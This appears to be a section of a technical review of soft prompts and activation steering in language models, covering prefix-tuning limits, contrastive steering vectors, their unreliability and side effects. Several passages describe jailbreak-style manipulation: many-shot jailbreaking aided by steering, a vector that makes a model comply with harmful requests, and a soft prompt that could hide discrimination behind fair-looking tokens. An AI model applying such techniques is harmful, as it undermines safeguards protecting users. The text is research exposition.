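Suppose the content is "not very good", with the scores and values below. (The numbers are invented, and real values have many more than two dimensions.)

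| Token | exp(score) | Value | Attention without prefix | Attention with prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | 6 | (1, 0) | 60% | 30% |
| very | 3 | (0, 1) | 30% | 15% |
| good | 1 | (1, 1) | 10% | 5% |
| prefix vector | 10 | (0, 4) | none | 50% |

The prefix changes the output from (0.7, 0.4) to (0.35, 2.2), which is half the original output plus half of (0, 4). But "not" still gets twice as much attention as "very" and six times as much as "good". A stronger prefix with an exponentiated score of 90 would leave the three words with 6%, 3% and 1% of the attention, in the same proportions. Fine-tuning could reverse the order because it can change the weights that produce the scores.

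With a prefix of one vector, the added vector always points in the direction of v₀, much as in activation steering, but its size depends on how much the token attends to the prefix. A prefix of k vectors adds a mixture of k values, so the direction can vary with the input. In the trained prefixes that Petrov and colleagues examined, the mixture hardly varied.

The proportions of attention among the content tokens are strictly fixed only if the head receives the same content activations with and without the prefix, as in the first layer. In later layers, the prefix has already shifted those activations, so the proportions can change. Petrov and colleagues argue that this indirect effect is still much more limited than the effect of changing the weights.

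### Eliciting old skills and learning new ones

Petrov and colleagues tested the limit in practice on very small transformers. They trained one with a single attention head to sort ten digits into ascending order, which it did with 91% accuracy. Full fine-tuning then taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, but a one-vector prefix scored 0%. The head had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, and the prefix could not reverse that.

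Another small transformer learned four tasks in equal proportions: sorting up, sorting down, adding one to every digit and adding two to every digit. With nothing to indicate the task, it did each about a quarter of the time. A learned prefix raised accuracy on the chosen task to between 90% and 98%. Each prefix also moved the activations at the last input position into a separate cluster, so it steered the model into a region of its latent space in a quite literal sense.

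Prefixes could also combine skills. With a learned ten-vector prefix, a 40-layer transformer trained on the same four tasks could sort the digits and then add one with 93% accuracy, though it had never seen that combination before. But a prefix reached only 1% accuracy on a task that replaced each digit with the number of times it occurred. In a smaller transformer, a prefix scored 0% on this counting task, while LoRA, a method that adds a small trainable correction to the weights, reached 92% with the same number of trainable parameters, so the prefix did not fail for lack of parameters.

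These experiments support task location, if the term includes combining familiar tasks. They are less informative about large models, which have many more skills to combine. Some of those skills may be general methods of learning from examples, so the large models that learned arbitrary labels and numerical rules from a prompt are not counterexamples to the theorem. Petrov and colleagues say that they mostly studied toy problems and that the extent of the limits in large models is an open question.

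Another way to check how much a prefix contributes by itself is to train it on a network with random weights. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) did this with GPT-2, and the prefixes did barely better than always guessing the most common label. Prefixes trained on the pretrained GPT-2 did far better, so most of their success must have come from pretraining.

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) found a limit on prompt tuning that follows from the Bayesian account. A network learned to predict tosses of coins whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability. A long run of tosses can adapt such a predictor to a coin with one particular bias. The target task instead used coins with one of two biases. No run of tosses can adapt the predictor fully to this task, because updating a uniform prior on tosses always gives a probability distribution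 with a single peak. Soft prompts improved the predictions but could not make them optimal. Changing the weights gave more flexibility.

### Why universality proofs do not remove the limit

Several later proofs seem to contradict this. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) showed that a single attention head with a suitable prefix can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. For functions of whole sequences, the construction needs more layers as the sequence gets longer. *Ask, and it shall be given* proved that there is a fixed-size transformer that can compute any computable function when given the right prompt.

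In these proofs the mathematician chooses the weights, but a pretrained model's weights are already set by its training. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) shows that a transformer with fixed weights cannot memorise some small datasets, whatever soft prompt it is given.

Hsu and Lai (2026) proved in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* that a one-layer transformer with random weights, rather than specially chosen ones, can approximate a broad class of functions when given a soft prompt constructed by formula. Each prefix vector stores one input to the function and its output. The attention head averages the stored outputs, giving most weight to those whose inputs are nearest the new input.

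This is compatible with the one-head limit. The input in Hsu and Lai's proof is a single token, so there is no attention among content tokens to rearrange, and all the flexibility comes from how the input attends to the prefix. Petrov's doctoral thesis, *Universal In-context Approximation* (2025), resolves the contradiction between the earlier results in much the same way.

But the prefix may have to be very long. For a function that changes at a limited rate and has d input dimensions, Hsu and Lai's bound on the squared error falls roughly in proportion to n^(−2/(2+d)), where n is the number of prefix vectors. Halving this bound takes about 4 times as many vectors when d is 2, and 64 times as many when d is 10.

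The proofs also weaken the inference, often drawn from learned prefixes, that a model already had whatever skill the prefix brings out. If a written prompt of a few words makes a model translate well, the model could already translate. But a soft prompt with 400,000 trained numbers can store a good deal about the task, so its success is weaker evidence of existing skill. Testing the same method on a random network, as *Probing via Prompting* did, helps to separate what the prefix learned from what the model could already do.

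### What soft prompts look like as words

One way to read a soft prompt is to replace each vector with the token whose embedding is nearest. Lester and colleagues found that the nearest tokens to a single vector often had related meanings, such as "entirely", "completely", "totally" and "100%". The possible answers to the task also tended to appear among the nearest tokens. In a prompt trained on yes-or-no questions, about 20% of them on nature and science, words like "science" and "technology" came up often. However, the tokens made little sense when read in order.

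Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, tested whether the words had to have anything to do with the task. They trained soft prompts for GPT-2 Large on five classification tasks, with an extra penalty for moving away from the embeddings of a text chosen in advance:

total loss = task loss + γ × distance from the chosen text

The experiments used 62 irrelevant texts, some instructions for other tasks and some random sentences. With γ = 0.01, the tokens nearest to the soft prompt usually reproduced the chosen text almost exactly, and accuracy fell by less than 2% on average compared with an unrestricted soft prompt. One soft prompt for rating film reviews read as a line of code that keeps a number within a range. It scored 50.5% on a five-way test, about the same as unrestricted prompts.

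Khashabi and colleagues then used accurate descriptions of the tasks as the chosen texts. Accuracy again fell by about 1.5% on average, so staying close to a correct description was no better than staying close to an irrelevant one. The restriction also reduced accuracy less in larger models. On one film-review task, the loss was 0.2% for the largest GPT-2, compared with 1.2% for the smallest.

The explanation is partly geometric. Infinitely many vectors have the same nearest token, just as many points on a map have the same nearest town. A deep network can respond very differently to two vectors in the same neighbourhood, so training can find one there that performs the task. This also creates a security risk. Someone could supply a soft prompt for ranking job applicants whose nearest tokens read as a fair description of the task, but which discriminates against a minority.

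The trained vectors solve the film-rating task and lie near the embeddings of the line of code, but this does not show that the code itself would be a good prompt, and Khashabi and colleagues do not claim that it would. Their result shows that the words nearest to a soft prompt are an unreliable guide to what it does. AutoPrompt is better evidence that a useful prompt need not be a sensible description, because its odd strings consist of real tokens.

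The Bayesian formula as it stands does not apply to soft prompts either. It uses the probability that each source would write the prefix, but sources write tokens, and the vectors in a soft prompt match no token. A soft prompt might still produce the same activations as strong evidence about the task, but the formula does not cover activations.

### Learned prefixes in 2025 and 2026

Most users of current models steer them with ordinary text. Training a prefix requires access to a model's embeddings and gradients, which commercial services generally do not provide. According to Petrov's thesis, researchers moved to prompting chatbots because they could send requests in plain language without managing hardware, and because the best models had become too large for most academic laboratories to fine-tune.

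Automated prompt search has also moved toward readable text. *Automatic Prompt Optimization with Prompt Distillation* (2025) describes later methods that don't use gradients, some of which use a language model to direct the search. People can read and edit the resulting prompts much more easily than strings such as "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally".

Learned prefixes remain an option for people who run an open model themselves and want one copy to serve many tasks. Recent research has used them to test theories of prompting, as in the coin experiment and Hsu and Lai's proof, and has tried to improve their design. According to the one-head formula, a prefix that takes little attention has little effect, but the more attention it takes, the less the content influences the output. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) moves the prefix out of the attention calculation so that it no longer takes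 attention from the content.

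## Steering with directions in the model's activations

In activation steering, the user picks a direction in the model's activation space and adds a vector along that direction at some layer, with no need for a prefix.

### A vector for a chosen sentence

In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters tested how much a single vector can make a frozen model do. They used the smallest GPT-2, whose activations have 768 numbers, and 256 sentences from film dialogue, classic books, news and Wikipedia. For each sentence, they began with a random vector z and used gradient descent to find the one that made the sentence most probable:

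best z = the z that maximises Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, z), summed over the sentence's tokens

GPT-2 then received only a start-of-text marker and the vector, and generated text by greedy decoding. The table gives the BLEU score of its output against the chosen sentence, where 100 is a perfect copy.

| Where they added the vector | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Embeddings, at every token | 34.0 |
| Layer 6 of 12, at every token | 100.0 |
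| Layer 6 of 12, at the first token only | 99.8 |
| Just before the output scores, at every token | 6.7 |

The vector worked in the middle of the network but failed at both ends. It failed at the output because a fixed vector there favours much the same tokens at every step, and no layers remain to turn it into a sequence.

The vector is large enough to encode a whole sentence, so perfect recovery does not show that GPT-2 already "contained" the sentences. At two bytes per number, the vector takes 1,536 bytes, while a sentence of 128 words takes about 900 bytes as plain text. To check whether the vectors were just storing the text, Subramani and colleagues also trained vectors for shuffled sentences and strings of random tokens. Recovery was worse for the shuffled sentences and worst for the random strings, so it must depend partly on what GPT-2 learned about English.

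The distances between vectors were more informative. For 63 of 64 sentences from books, all eight random starting points led to a vector that reproduced the sentence perfectly. The eight vectors for a sentence differed, but they were much closer to one another than to the vectors for other sentences, and their average recovered the sentence almost perfectly. Across sentences, the similarity of two vectors correlated at 0.52 with human ratings of how similar the sentences were in meaning. Averaging GPT-2's ordinary activations gave a correlation of only 0.26, while methods trained for the purpose reached 0.77.

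If nearby vectors mean similar things, arithmetic on them might change the meaning predictably. Subramani and colleagues took the average vector for 100 positive reviews, subtracted the average for 100 negative ones, and added a multiple of the difference to the vector for a new review. At 1.5 times the difference, "the desserts were very bland" became "the desserts were very tasty". Making positive reviews negative worked less well. A review praising the taste turned into a loop about bitterness at 1.5 times the difference, and became a normal complaint only at 2. Much of the space also seems to hold no sentences. Of 24 vectors drawn at random from the range that real vectors occupy, 19 produced only a word or a phrase.

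### Activation addition

Running gradient descent for every vector is slow. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, showed that subtracting the activations of two short prompts can be enough. To make GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, more loving, activation addition goes as follows:

1. Run the model on the prompt "Love" and record the activations entering one layer, such as layer 6.
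2. Do the same for "Hate", padding the shorter prompt with spaces if the two differ in length.
3. Subtract the second set of activations from the first.
4. Multiply the difference by a coefficient c, which sets the strength.
5. Run the model on the user's prompt as far as the same layer, add the result to the activations of the first few tokens, and let the remaining layers continue as usual.

With h for an activation from the user's prompt and h₊ and h₋ for those from the two contrasting prompts, the new activation is

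h′ = h + c × (h₊ − h₋)

Later tokens feel the change because they attend to the altered ones. After "I hate you because", unsteered GPT-2 XL wrote an insult, and the steered model wrote a declaration of love. (Turner and colleagues showed the best of three completions for such examples.)

Subtracting the activations for "Hate" matters because the activations for "Love" also reflect that the prompt is one short English word with a capital letter. "Hate" shares those properties, so they largely cancel. In the first version of the paper, *Activation Addition*, adding the positive prompt's activations alone worked less well than adding the difference.

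In one quantitative test, GPT-2 XL continued the prompt "I went up to my friend and said" while steered by a vector computed from "weddings" minus a blank prompt. At the best layer, more than 90% of completions contained a word such as "bride" or "marriage", compared with about 2% without steering. A single such word was enough to count, and weddings seem to have been a favourable choice. When GPT-3.5 judged whether completions were about various other topics, steering raised the share by 5–20%, but it didn't help for art. An hour of trying also failed to produce a vector that made GPT-2 write French.

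Tests on film reviews showed the drawback of steering more clearly. Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, had to continue a negative review in a positive tone. It succeeded 42% of the time without steering and 67% with the vector, but the perplexity of its text, a measure of how improbable the text is under another model, rose from 6 to 15. When the task was to continue a positive review in a negative tone, steering raised the success rate from 14% to 27%.

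Turner and colleagues also conclude that the later layers respond to the added direction, because adding it changes the output as expected. Karvonen's skill vector supports the same inference for chess. A probe that reads a property from the activations shows only that the information is there, and the model might never use it.

### Averaging over many pairs

A single pair of prompts differs in more than the intended property. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, therefore averaged over hundreds of pairs. Each pair is a two-option question, followed once by the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once by the other letter. With a(q, y) for the activation at the answer letter y after question q, the vector is

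v = (1/n) × Σ [a(q, y₊) − a(q, y₋)], summed over n questions

Each question appears on both sides of the subtraction, so its subject cancels. The answer letters also cancel if A shows the behaviour about as often as B. Other accidental differences vary in direction from pair to pair. If they are independent, their average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so with 100 pairs it is about a tenth of the size typical of a single pair. Averaging cannot remove a difference that all the pairs share. For example, if the polite examples are always longer, the politeness vector will also represent length.

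Here is the calculation in two dimensions, with invented numbers. Suppose the first number in an activation tracks how favourable a review is and the second how formal it is.

| Pair | Favourable review | Unfavourable review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 2) | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| 2 | (4, 1) | (2, 3) | (2, −2) |
| 3 | (2, 3) | (0, 2) | (2, 1) |
| Average | (3, 2) | (1, 2) | (2, 0) |

The average of the differences equals the difference between the two averages, so people also call this a difference-in-means vector. For a new review with activation (0.5, 2) and a coefficient of 1.5, the steered activation is (0.5, 2) + 1.5 × (2, 0) = (3.5, 2). If the later layers' score for "lovely" minus their score for "dreadful" equals the activation's first number minus 2, steering raises the probability of "lovely", out of those two words, from 18% to 82%. The vector from pair 2 alone would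 have moved the activation to (3.5, −1), making the review just as favourable but much less formal.

Panickssery and colleagues tested steering on seven behaviours in Llama 2 Chat, an instruction-following model, adding the vector at every token after the user's prompt. In the 13-billion-parameter version, the average probability of the answer that accepted human correction was 57% without steering, 83% with the vector added and 45% with it subtracted. The same procedure failed for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. The average probability of the sycophantic answer was 63% without steering and fell slightly whether they added the vector (60%) or subtracted it (56%). In the 7-billion-parameter version, however, a sycophancy vector worked in free text. When a user proposed eating only dessert at every meal, the model praised the idea with the vector added and objected on health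 grounds with it subtracted.

### The vectors inside few-shot prompts

In all these methods, a researcher builds the vector. Two papers from 2023 found that a similar vector forms in a model when it reads solved examples. Hendel, Geva and Globerson, in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, gave models lists of pairs, such as countries and their capitals, with an arrow between the two items. The list ended with an unrelated dummy item and an arrow, and they recorded the activation at that last arrow. They then gave the model a new country and an arrow, without examples, and replaced the activation at the arrow with the recorded one. The dummy item ensured that the recorded activation could not contain the answer. The model kept most of the accuracy it had with the examples present. When the prompt contained examples of a different task, the model usually performed the inserted vector's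 task instead.

Todd and colleagues, in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced the effect to a small number of attention heads. They averaged each head's output over many few-shot prompts for one task, such as giving the opposite of a word, and summed the averages into one vector. Adding this vector when the prompt had no examples made the model do the task far more often, though not always as well as it did with examples. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences that looked nothing like the lists of examples used to build it.

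In these experiments, the model compresses what the examples have in common into an internal state that still works when the examples are removed. This state is a physical counterpart to the latent variable z in the statistical account of prompting, which summarises the information a prefix gives about its source. But the experiments don't settle the dispute about learning. Most of the tasks would have appeared in any large model's pretraining data, so a vector that merely points to a known task would explain the results. Tasks with arbitrary labels would be a better test.

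### Vectors that push the wrong way

Steering can work on average and still backfire on many inputs. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured this for 36 behaviours in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat. Braun built each vector from 250 pairs, using Panickssery and colleagues' method, and tested it on 500 new questions. For each question, Braun subtracted the score of the other answer from the score of the answer showing the behaviour, with and without steering.

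For about a third of questions, steering moved this difference in the wrong direction. The share ranged from 3% for the most reliable behaviour to 50% for the least reliable, the share expected from a vector with no consistent effect. A move in the wrong direction may be too small to change the answer, so the model did not necessarily give the opposite answer in a third of cases.

Braun's explanation begins with how well the pairs agree. The vector (2, 0) in the worked example came from three differences that all pointed roughly the same way. The differences (4, 1), (4, −1) and (−2, 0) have the same average, but the third points in exactly the opposite direction, so adding (2, 0) to an input of that kind would weaken the behaviour. Cosine similarity measures this agreement:

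cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors in opposite directions. The three differences in the table have an average similarity of 0.83 with their mean, while the other three average only 0.31. Across the 36 behaviours, higher agreement was associated with larger steering effects and fewer questions where steering shifted the answer the wrong way.

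A second measure also predicted success. Braun projected the activations for the two kinds of answer onto the line between their averages and computed

d′ = |difference between the two means| / √(average of the two variances)

If the means are 2 apart and each group has a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups hardly overlap. With a standard deviation of 2, d′ is 1 and they overlap heavily. Behaviours with a high d′ were easier to steer. For some of the others, a trained classifier could find a different direction that separated the groups well. In those cases, the activations evidently differed between the two answers, but the difference between the means captured this poorly.

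Braun tried seven kinds of training prompt, some with instructions or solved examples that encouraged the behaviour. No kind was clearly best, and all of them left between 29% and 43% of questions moving the wrong way. Vectors for the same behaviour sometimes pointed in very different directions, with similarities as low as 0.07, but they tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. Braun takes this to mean that some behaviours have no single straight direction in the model. The evidence fits that explanation, but it consists of correlations in one model on multiple-choice questions. Earlier work by Daniel Tan and others, which Braun extends, makes it less likely that the problem is limited to Llama 2. They found that mostly the same behaviours were easy or hard to steer in Llama 2 and a Qwen model, and that vectors worked less well when instructions in the prompt differed from those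 used to build them.

### Too much strength

Raising the coefficient to strengthen a weak effect soon damages the text. Panickssery and colleagues kept to small multipliers because larger ones reduced the quality of free text, by the judgment of both GPT-4 and human readers. In tests that steered models away from toxicity or toward fear and sadness, *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) found that the intended effect levelled off as strength increased, while perplexity and repetition rose sharply.

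*Why Steering Works* (2026) explains this by assuming that a model's normal activations lie on or near a curved surface, or manifold, within the much larger space of possible activations. The later layers learned to handle points near that surface. Steering moves activations in a straight line, so a large enough step takes them away from the surface. On a circle of radius 1, for example, a step of 0.2 along the tangent ends only 0.02 outside the circle, but a step of 1 ends 0.41 outside. The shape of the real surface is unknown, and the paper assumes, without deriving it, that output gets worse with distance from the surface.

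One experiment supports the idea fairly directly. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) trained a second network on a model's normal activations and used it to pull steered activations back toward them. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama base model, this made the text more fluent at the same level of the intended concept. The steering vectors in this experiment often had to be at least as long as the activation itself, which makes it less surprising that steering can break a model.

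Larger models may tolerate stronger steering. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) compared Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and found that the larger one reached the same peak effect with less damage at high strengths. Its curve looked like the smaller model's stretched over a wider range of strengths, so the same multiplier may simply steer the larger model less.

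Incoherent text can also make a steered model look safer than it is. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, steered Qwen3.5-27B with a vector that made it comply with harmful requests. As steering strength rose from 1 to 5, the average coherence score fell from 94 to 4 out of 100. The share of coherent harmful answers rose and then fell to zero, but by then only 4 of 313 answers were coherent enough to count.

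### Changes nobody asked for

To get the vector in that experiment, Cao and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the model on insecure code, ran the copy and the original on the same programming requests, and averaged the difference in their activations. Adding this vector to the original model's activations produced harmful answers on unrelated subjects such as disinformation and fraud, often at a higher rate than in the fine-tuned copy. Vectors from training on secure code had no comparable effect. The steered model therefore showed emergent misalignment without any change to its weights.

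Milder side effects are common. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) built vectors for 67 behaviours in three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. In each model, between 47 and 52 of the vectors reliably changed the behaviour they were built for. Ong and colleagues applied those vectors at five strengths, had another language model score every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours, and calculated how each score changed with strength.

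Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a side effect, or roughly 22 to 33 for each steered behaviour. The typical side effect was modest, at 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of steering strengths, but random vectors moved the scores by less than 0.01. A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation. Steering tended to make the model either more elaborate, with more initiative and deeper explanations, or more terse.

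Some of these links are nearly true by definition, since an answer can hardly become both more detailed and more concise. But definitions cannot explain all of the links, because the strongest pattern in the scores of unsteered answers accounted for only about a tenth of the variation. Answer length explained at most 19% of the side effects.

Many practitioners check for side effects by computing the cosine similarity between two steering vectors. This similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of several refinements reached 23%. One reason is that a pair of vectors has a single similarity value, but the side effect often depends on which of the two is used to steer. In the smallest model, steering toward thoroughness made answers admit more uncertainty, but steering toward admitting uncertainty made them less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours that affected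 each other, 18–26% had effects with opposite signs, as in this example.

Two steering vectors can be at right angles and still affect each other's behaviours. Suppose the vectors for behaviours A and B are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Suppose also that the later layers express A in proportion to the first number minus half the second, and B in proportion to half the first number plus the second. Steering toward A then raises B by 0.5, and steering toward B lowers A by 0.5, although the cosine similarity is zero. The same problem affects safety checks. A vector's similarity to the direction for refusing requests had no positive correlation with its measured effect on refusals, so a low similarity is no evidence that a vector is safe.

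Ong and colleagues did better by treating the two behaviours differently, as the example does. They used unsteered answers to learn a matrix W, which estimates what the next four or five layers do to an activation, and a probe r for each behaviour, which estimates that behaviour's score from the result. The predicted effect of vector v on that behaviour is (Wv) · r. For the tenth of effects it predicted to be strongest, the method got the direction right 68–78% of the time, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common direction. It predicted size less well, and knowing how easily a behaviour shifts under steering in general helped more with that. The scores are also open to question. A second language model agreed closely with the one that produced them, but blind human ratings reproduced the first model's ordering for only four of fifteen headline behaviours.

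## How prompts and activation directions compare

A user who wants cheerful replies can ask for them in the prompt or add a "cheerful" vector to the model's activations. The two methods have similar effects on the output, and these effects seem to add up when a user combines them, but the methods act differently inside the model. Which works better depends on the behaviour and on how much harm to the model's other abilities the user will accept.

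### Examples add evidence, and steering shifts the prior

In the Bayesian account of prompting, a prefix is evidence about the source of a text. Eric Bigelow, Daniel Wurgaft and colleagues extended this account to steering in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025, revised 2026). They treat the model as choosing between a target concept c, such as a psychopathic persona, and its complement c′, which covers everything else. With only two options, Bayes' rule is simplest as a sum of logarithms:

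log [p(c | x) / p(c′ | x)] = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)]

The left side is the log odds of the concept after the prompt x. The right side adds the evidence from the prompt to the prior log odds.

Suppose the prompt contains N examples, all answered as the persona would answer. For an ideal reasoner who finds each example equally informative, the evidence would grow in proportion to N. Language models gain less from each further example. Earlier work found that a model's loss on the nth example falls roughly as A/n^α, with α between 0 and 1. Adding this up over N examples gives approximately

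A × (1/1^α + 1/2^α + … + 1/N^α) ≈ [A/(1 − α)] × N^(1−α)

Bigelow and colleagues assume that the evidence grows at the same rate, and write γ for A/(1 − α).

For steering, they assume that the log odds depend on a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, as in a linear probe. Adding m times a direction d then changes the log odds by a × m, where a is a constant, whatever the prompt was. Because this shift is the same for every prompt, they interpret it as a change in the prior. With b for the prior log odds before steering, the whole formula is

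log odds = a × m + b + γ × N^(1−α)

and the probability of the persona's answer is 1/(1 + exp(−log odds)). The table uses invented values: a = 2, b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5.

| Examples in the prompt | No steering | Steering with m = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 2% |
| 4 | 2% | 12% |
| 16 | 12% | 50% |
| 36 | 50% | 88% |
| 64 | 88% | 98% |
| 100 | 98% | 99.8% |

Each column follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Steering adds 2 to the log odds in every row, but it raises the probability by less than 2 points with no examples and by 38 points with 16. A small change in either control can therefore cause a sudden change in behaviour if the model is already near the tipping point. Setting the log odds to zero gives the number of examples at that point:

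N* = [−(a × m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

In the example, N* is 36 without steering and 16 with it. The formula is relevant to many-shot jailbreaking, in which an attacker fills a long prompt with examples of an assistant misbehaving until the model does the same. A vector that steers the model slightly towards the misbehaviour would let the attack succeed with fewer examples.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with five personas: a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, a moral nihilist and someone who believes life has no meaning. Each question asked whether a statement was something the model would say, and the persona's answer was "yes" half the time. The prompts contained up to 128 examples. After fitting the four constants for each persona, the researchers predicted the model's behaviour at steering strengths they had left out of the fitting, and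 these predictions correlated at 0.98 with the actual probabilities. The correlation was 0.97 or 0.98 for three other models, including a 70-billion-parameter Llama. For the three smaller models, the predicted tipping points correlated with the real ones at 0.91 to 0.97.

In the flipped-label sentiment task, the model labels sentences from financial news as positive, neutral or negative, with the meanings of the three labels switched. Its tendency to use the ordinary meanings appears in the formula as a strongly negative b. Steering with a vector that points from the normal labelling toward the switched one partly offsets this, so the prompt needs fewer examples.

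The high correlations support the shape of the formula more than its interpretation. Most of the left-out strengths lay between strengths used for fitting, so the test mostly measured interpolation. Any process that adds two influences and passes the total through an S-curve would fit equally well, whether or not the model has anything like a belief. Changing the prior and adding a fixed amount of evidence would also produce the same results, since either would add a constant to the log odds.

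The formula fits averages over many prompts better than it fits single answers, which is consistent with Braun's finding that steering moved the answers to about a third of individual questions in the wrong direction. The formula also holds only for moderate steering. At large strengths, the answers drifted toward 50% "yes" and 50% "no", even after long prompts full of examples. On Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft, steering had no clear effect.

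### A prompt acts strongly on some tokens and hardly on others

Two methods can shift the output in the same way while changing the activations differently. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured what a prompt does to each token. They had a model write a response after an instruction such as one to be sycophantic. They then ran the same response through the model without the instruction and subtracted:

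change at token i = activation with the instruction − activation without it

The change from prompting varied by token, whereas an ordinary steering vector makes the same change at every token. In Llama-3.2-3B, the change was large at some tokens of a sycophantic response and close to zero at others. Other traits and models showed the same unevenness.

Heyman and Vandeputte then built a small module to replace the prompt, which they call prompt steering replacement (PSR). It adds a vector whose length depends on the token:

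new activation = h + α × λ(h) × z, where λ(h) = max(0, w · h + k)

Here h is the token's activation, z is the steering direction and α sets the overall strength. Training determines z, w and k. With k = −1, for example, a token with w · h = 0.4 gets no steering, and a token with w · h = 3 gets twice the vector z. The module can act at one layer or have separate values of z, w and k at every layer.

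To train the module, the researchers collected the model's prompted responses, discarded those that were incoherent or lacked the trait, and adjusted the module until its activations came close to the prompted ones. Because the module learns only from responses where the prompt worked, it can in principle do better than the prompt.

The table gives scores out of 100 for how strongly three models expressed a trait, averaged over evil, sycophantic and hallucinating personas. To make the comparison fair, Heyman and Vandeputte set each steering method's strength so that its text was as coherent as the prompted text.

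| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
| Difference-in-means vector, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Constant vector trained to imitate the prompt, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| PSR, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Constant vectors trained to imitate the prompt, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| PSR, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |

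Varying the steering strength by token helped a lot when the method steered only one layer, but made little difference when it steered every layer. Most of the improvement over an ordinary steering vector therefore came from learning from the prompt's effects and from steering every layer.

A comparison of activations suggests why constant vectors can still work. In Llama-3.2-3B, adding a constant vector at one layer left that layer's activations further from the prompted ones than they were without steering, but later layers partly corrected this. With PSR at all layers, the activations from layer 10 onward were closer to the prompted ones than were activations from differently worded prompts for the same trait.

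PSR did less well with formatting instructions, where Gemma-2-9B complied 85.7% of the time with a prompt and 71.9% with the best version of PSR. Some instructions contain a number, such as how many sections to write, and a direction trained for "several sections" cannot convey that the user wants three. Using both methods worked best. Adding one-layer PSR to the prompt raised compliance to 93.1% on Gemma-2-9B and from 72.5% to 89.8% on Phi-3-mini. The belief formula predicts this if the two influences add. However, the combination can make the text worse. On a Mistral model, the coherence score fell from 81.5 to 75.5.

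### When changing one token equals adding another

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, asked when changing an existing token's activation has exactly the same effect as adding a token to the prompt. Like the proof about learned prefixes, theirs concerns a single attention head. Suppose the last token of the input has weight u and value v, and an added prompt token would have weight u′ and value v′. (These are weights before the head rescales them to add up to 1.) The head's output is the same without the added token if the last token takes on

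new weight = u + u′

new value = (u × v + u′ × v′) / (u + u′)

If u = 3, v = (1, 0), u′ = 1 and v′ = (1, 4), the last token needs weight 4 and value (1, 1). If the other tokens have a total weight of 6 and an average value of (0, 1), the output is (0.4, 1) either way.

A steering vector must produce both the new weight and the new value. Moving the last token's activation a fraction u′/(u + u′) of the way toward the prompt token's activation gives the right value, but usually the wrong weight. To correct the weight, the vector needs a component that changes how much attention the token receives without changing its value. Zhu and Zhu proved that an exact match exists whenever the head allows such a component. The one-head limit on learned prefixes also doesn't apply to steering, because changing a content token's activation can change its share of attention relative to the other content tokens.

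An exact match for one attending token may fail for the next. Suppose a later token gives the prompt token a weight of 3 instead of 1, with everything else as before. The combined value becomes (1, 2), but the steered token's value is still (1, 1). The attending token affects these weights through its query, a vector that the head compares with the other tokens' keys. In a head whose queries have 128 numbers, the query can change in at least 126 independent directions without breaking the match. Each extra prompt token or steered token can remove one more direction, so a match with a long prompt is harder to preserve. As expected, Zhu and Zhu found that in OLMo 3 7B, an open model, the error grew as queries moved away from the set that preserves the match, and it generally grew with the number of tokens.

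The theorems cover one layer, assume the same continuation in both cases, and take the activations of the context as given before the intervention. They also leave out the model's normalisation steps and its encoding of token positions, although the OLMo measurements included both. In ordinary use, an added prompt token changes the activations at every later layer and then the generated text. The matching vector also depends on the prompt and context, so the theorems do not show that a ready-made steering vector is equivalent to any prompt. However, Zhu and Zhu found that their constructed vectors correlated highly with difference-in-means vectors.

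Their practical experiments used what they call prefix steering, which adds a difference-in-means vector only at the last token of the prompt, or at five tokens starting there. They tried it on Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and OLMo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion. The five tasks were refusing harmful requests, controlling sentiment, being polite, putting the final answer to a maths problem in a box, and giving that answer in plain text.

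Steering a single token often kept much of the effect of steering every token and did less harm to accuracy on tests of knowledge or mathematics. Steering five tokens gave more control but reduced accuracy somewhat. Prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, while steering did better on refusals and plain-text answers. Models tend to box mathematical answers by default, and steering may have an advantage when the requested behavior goes against such a default.

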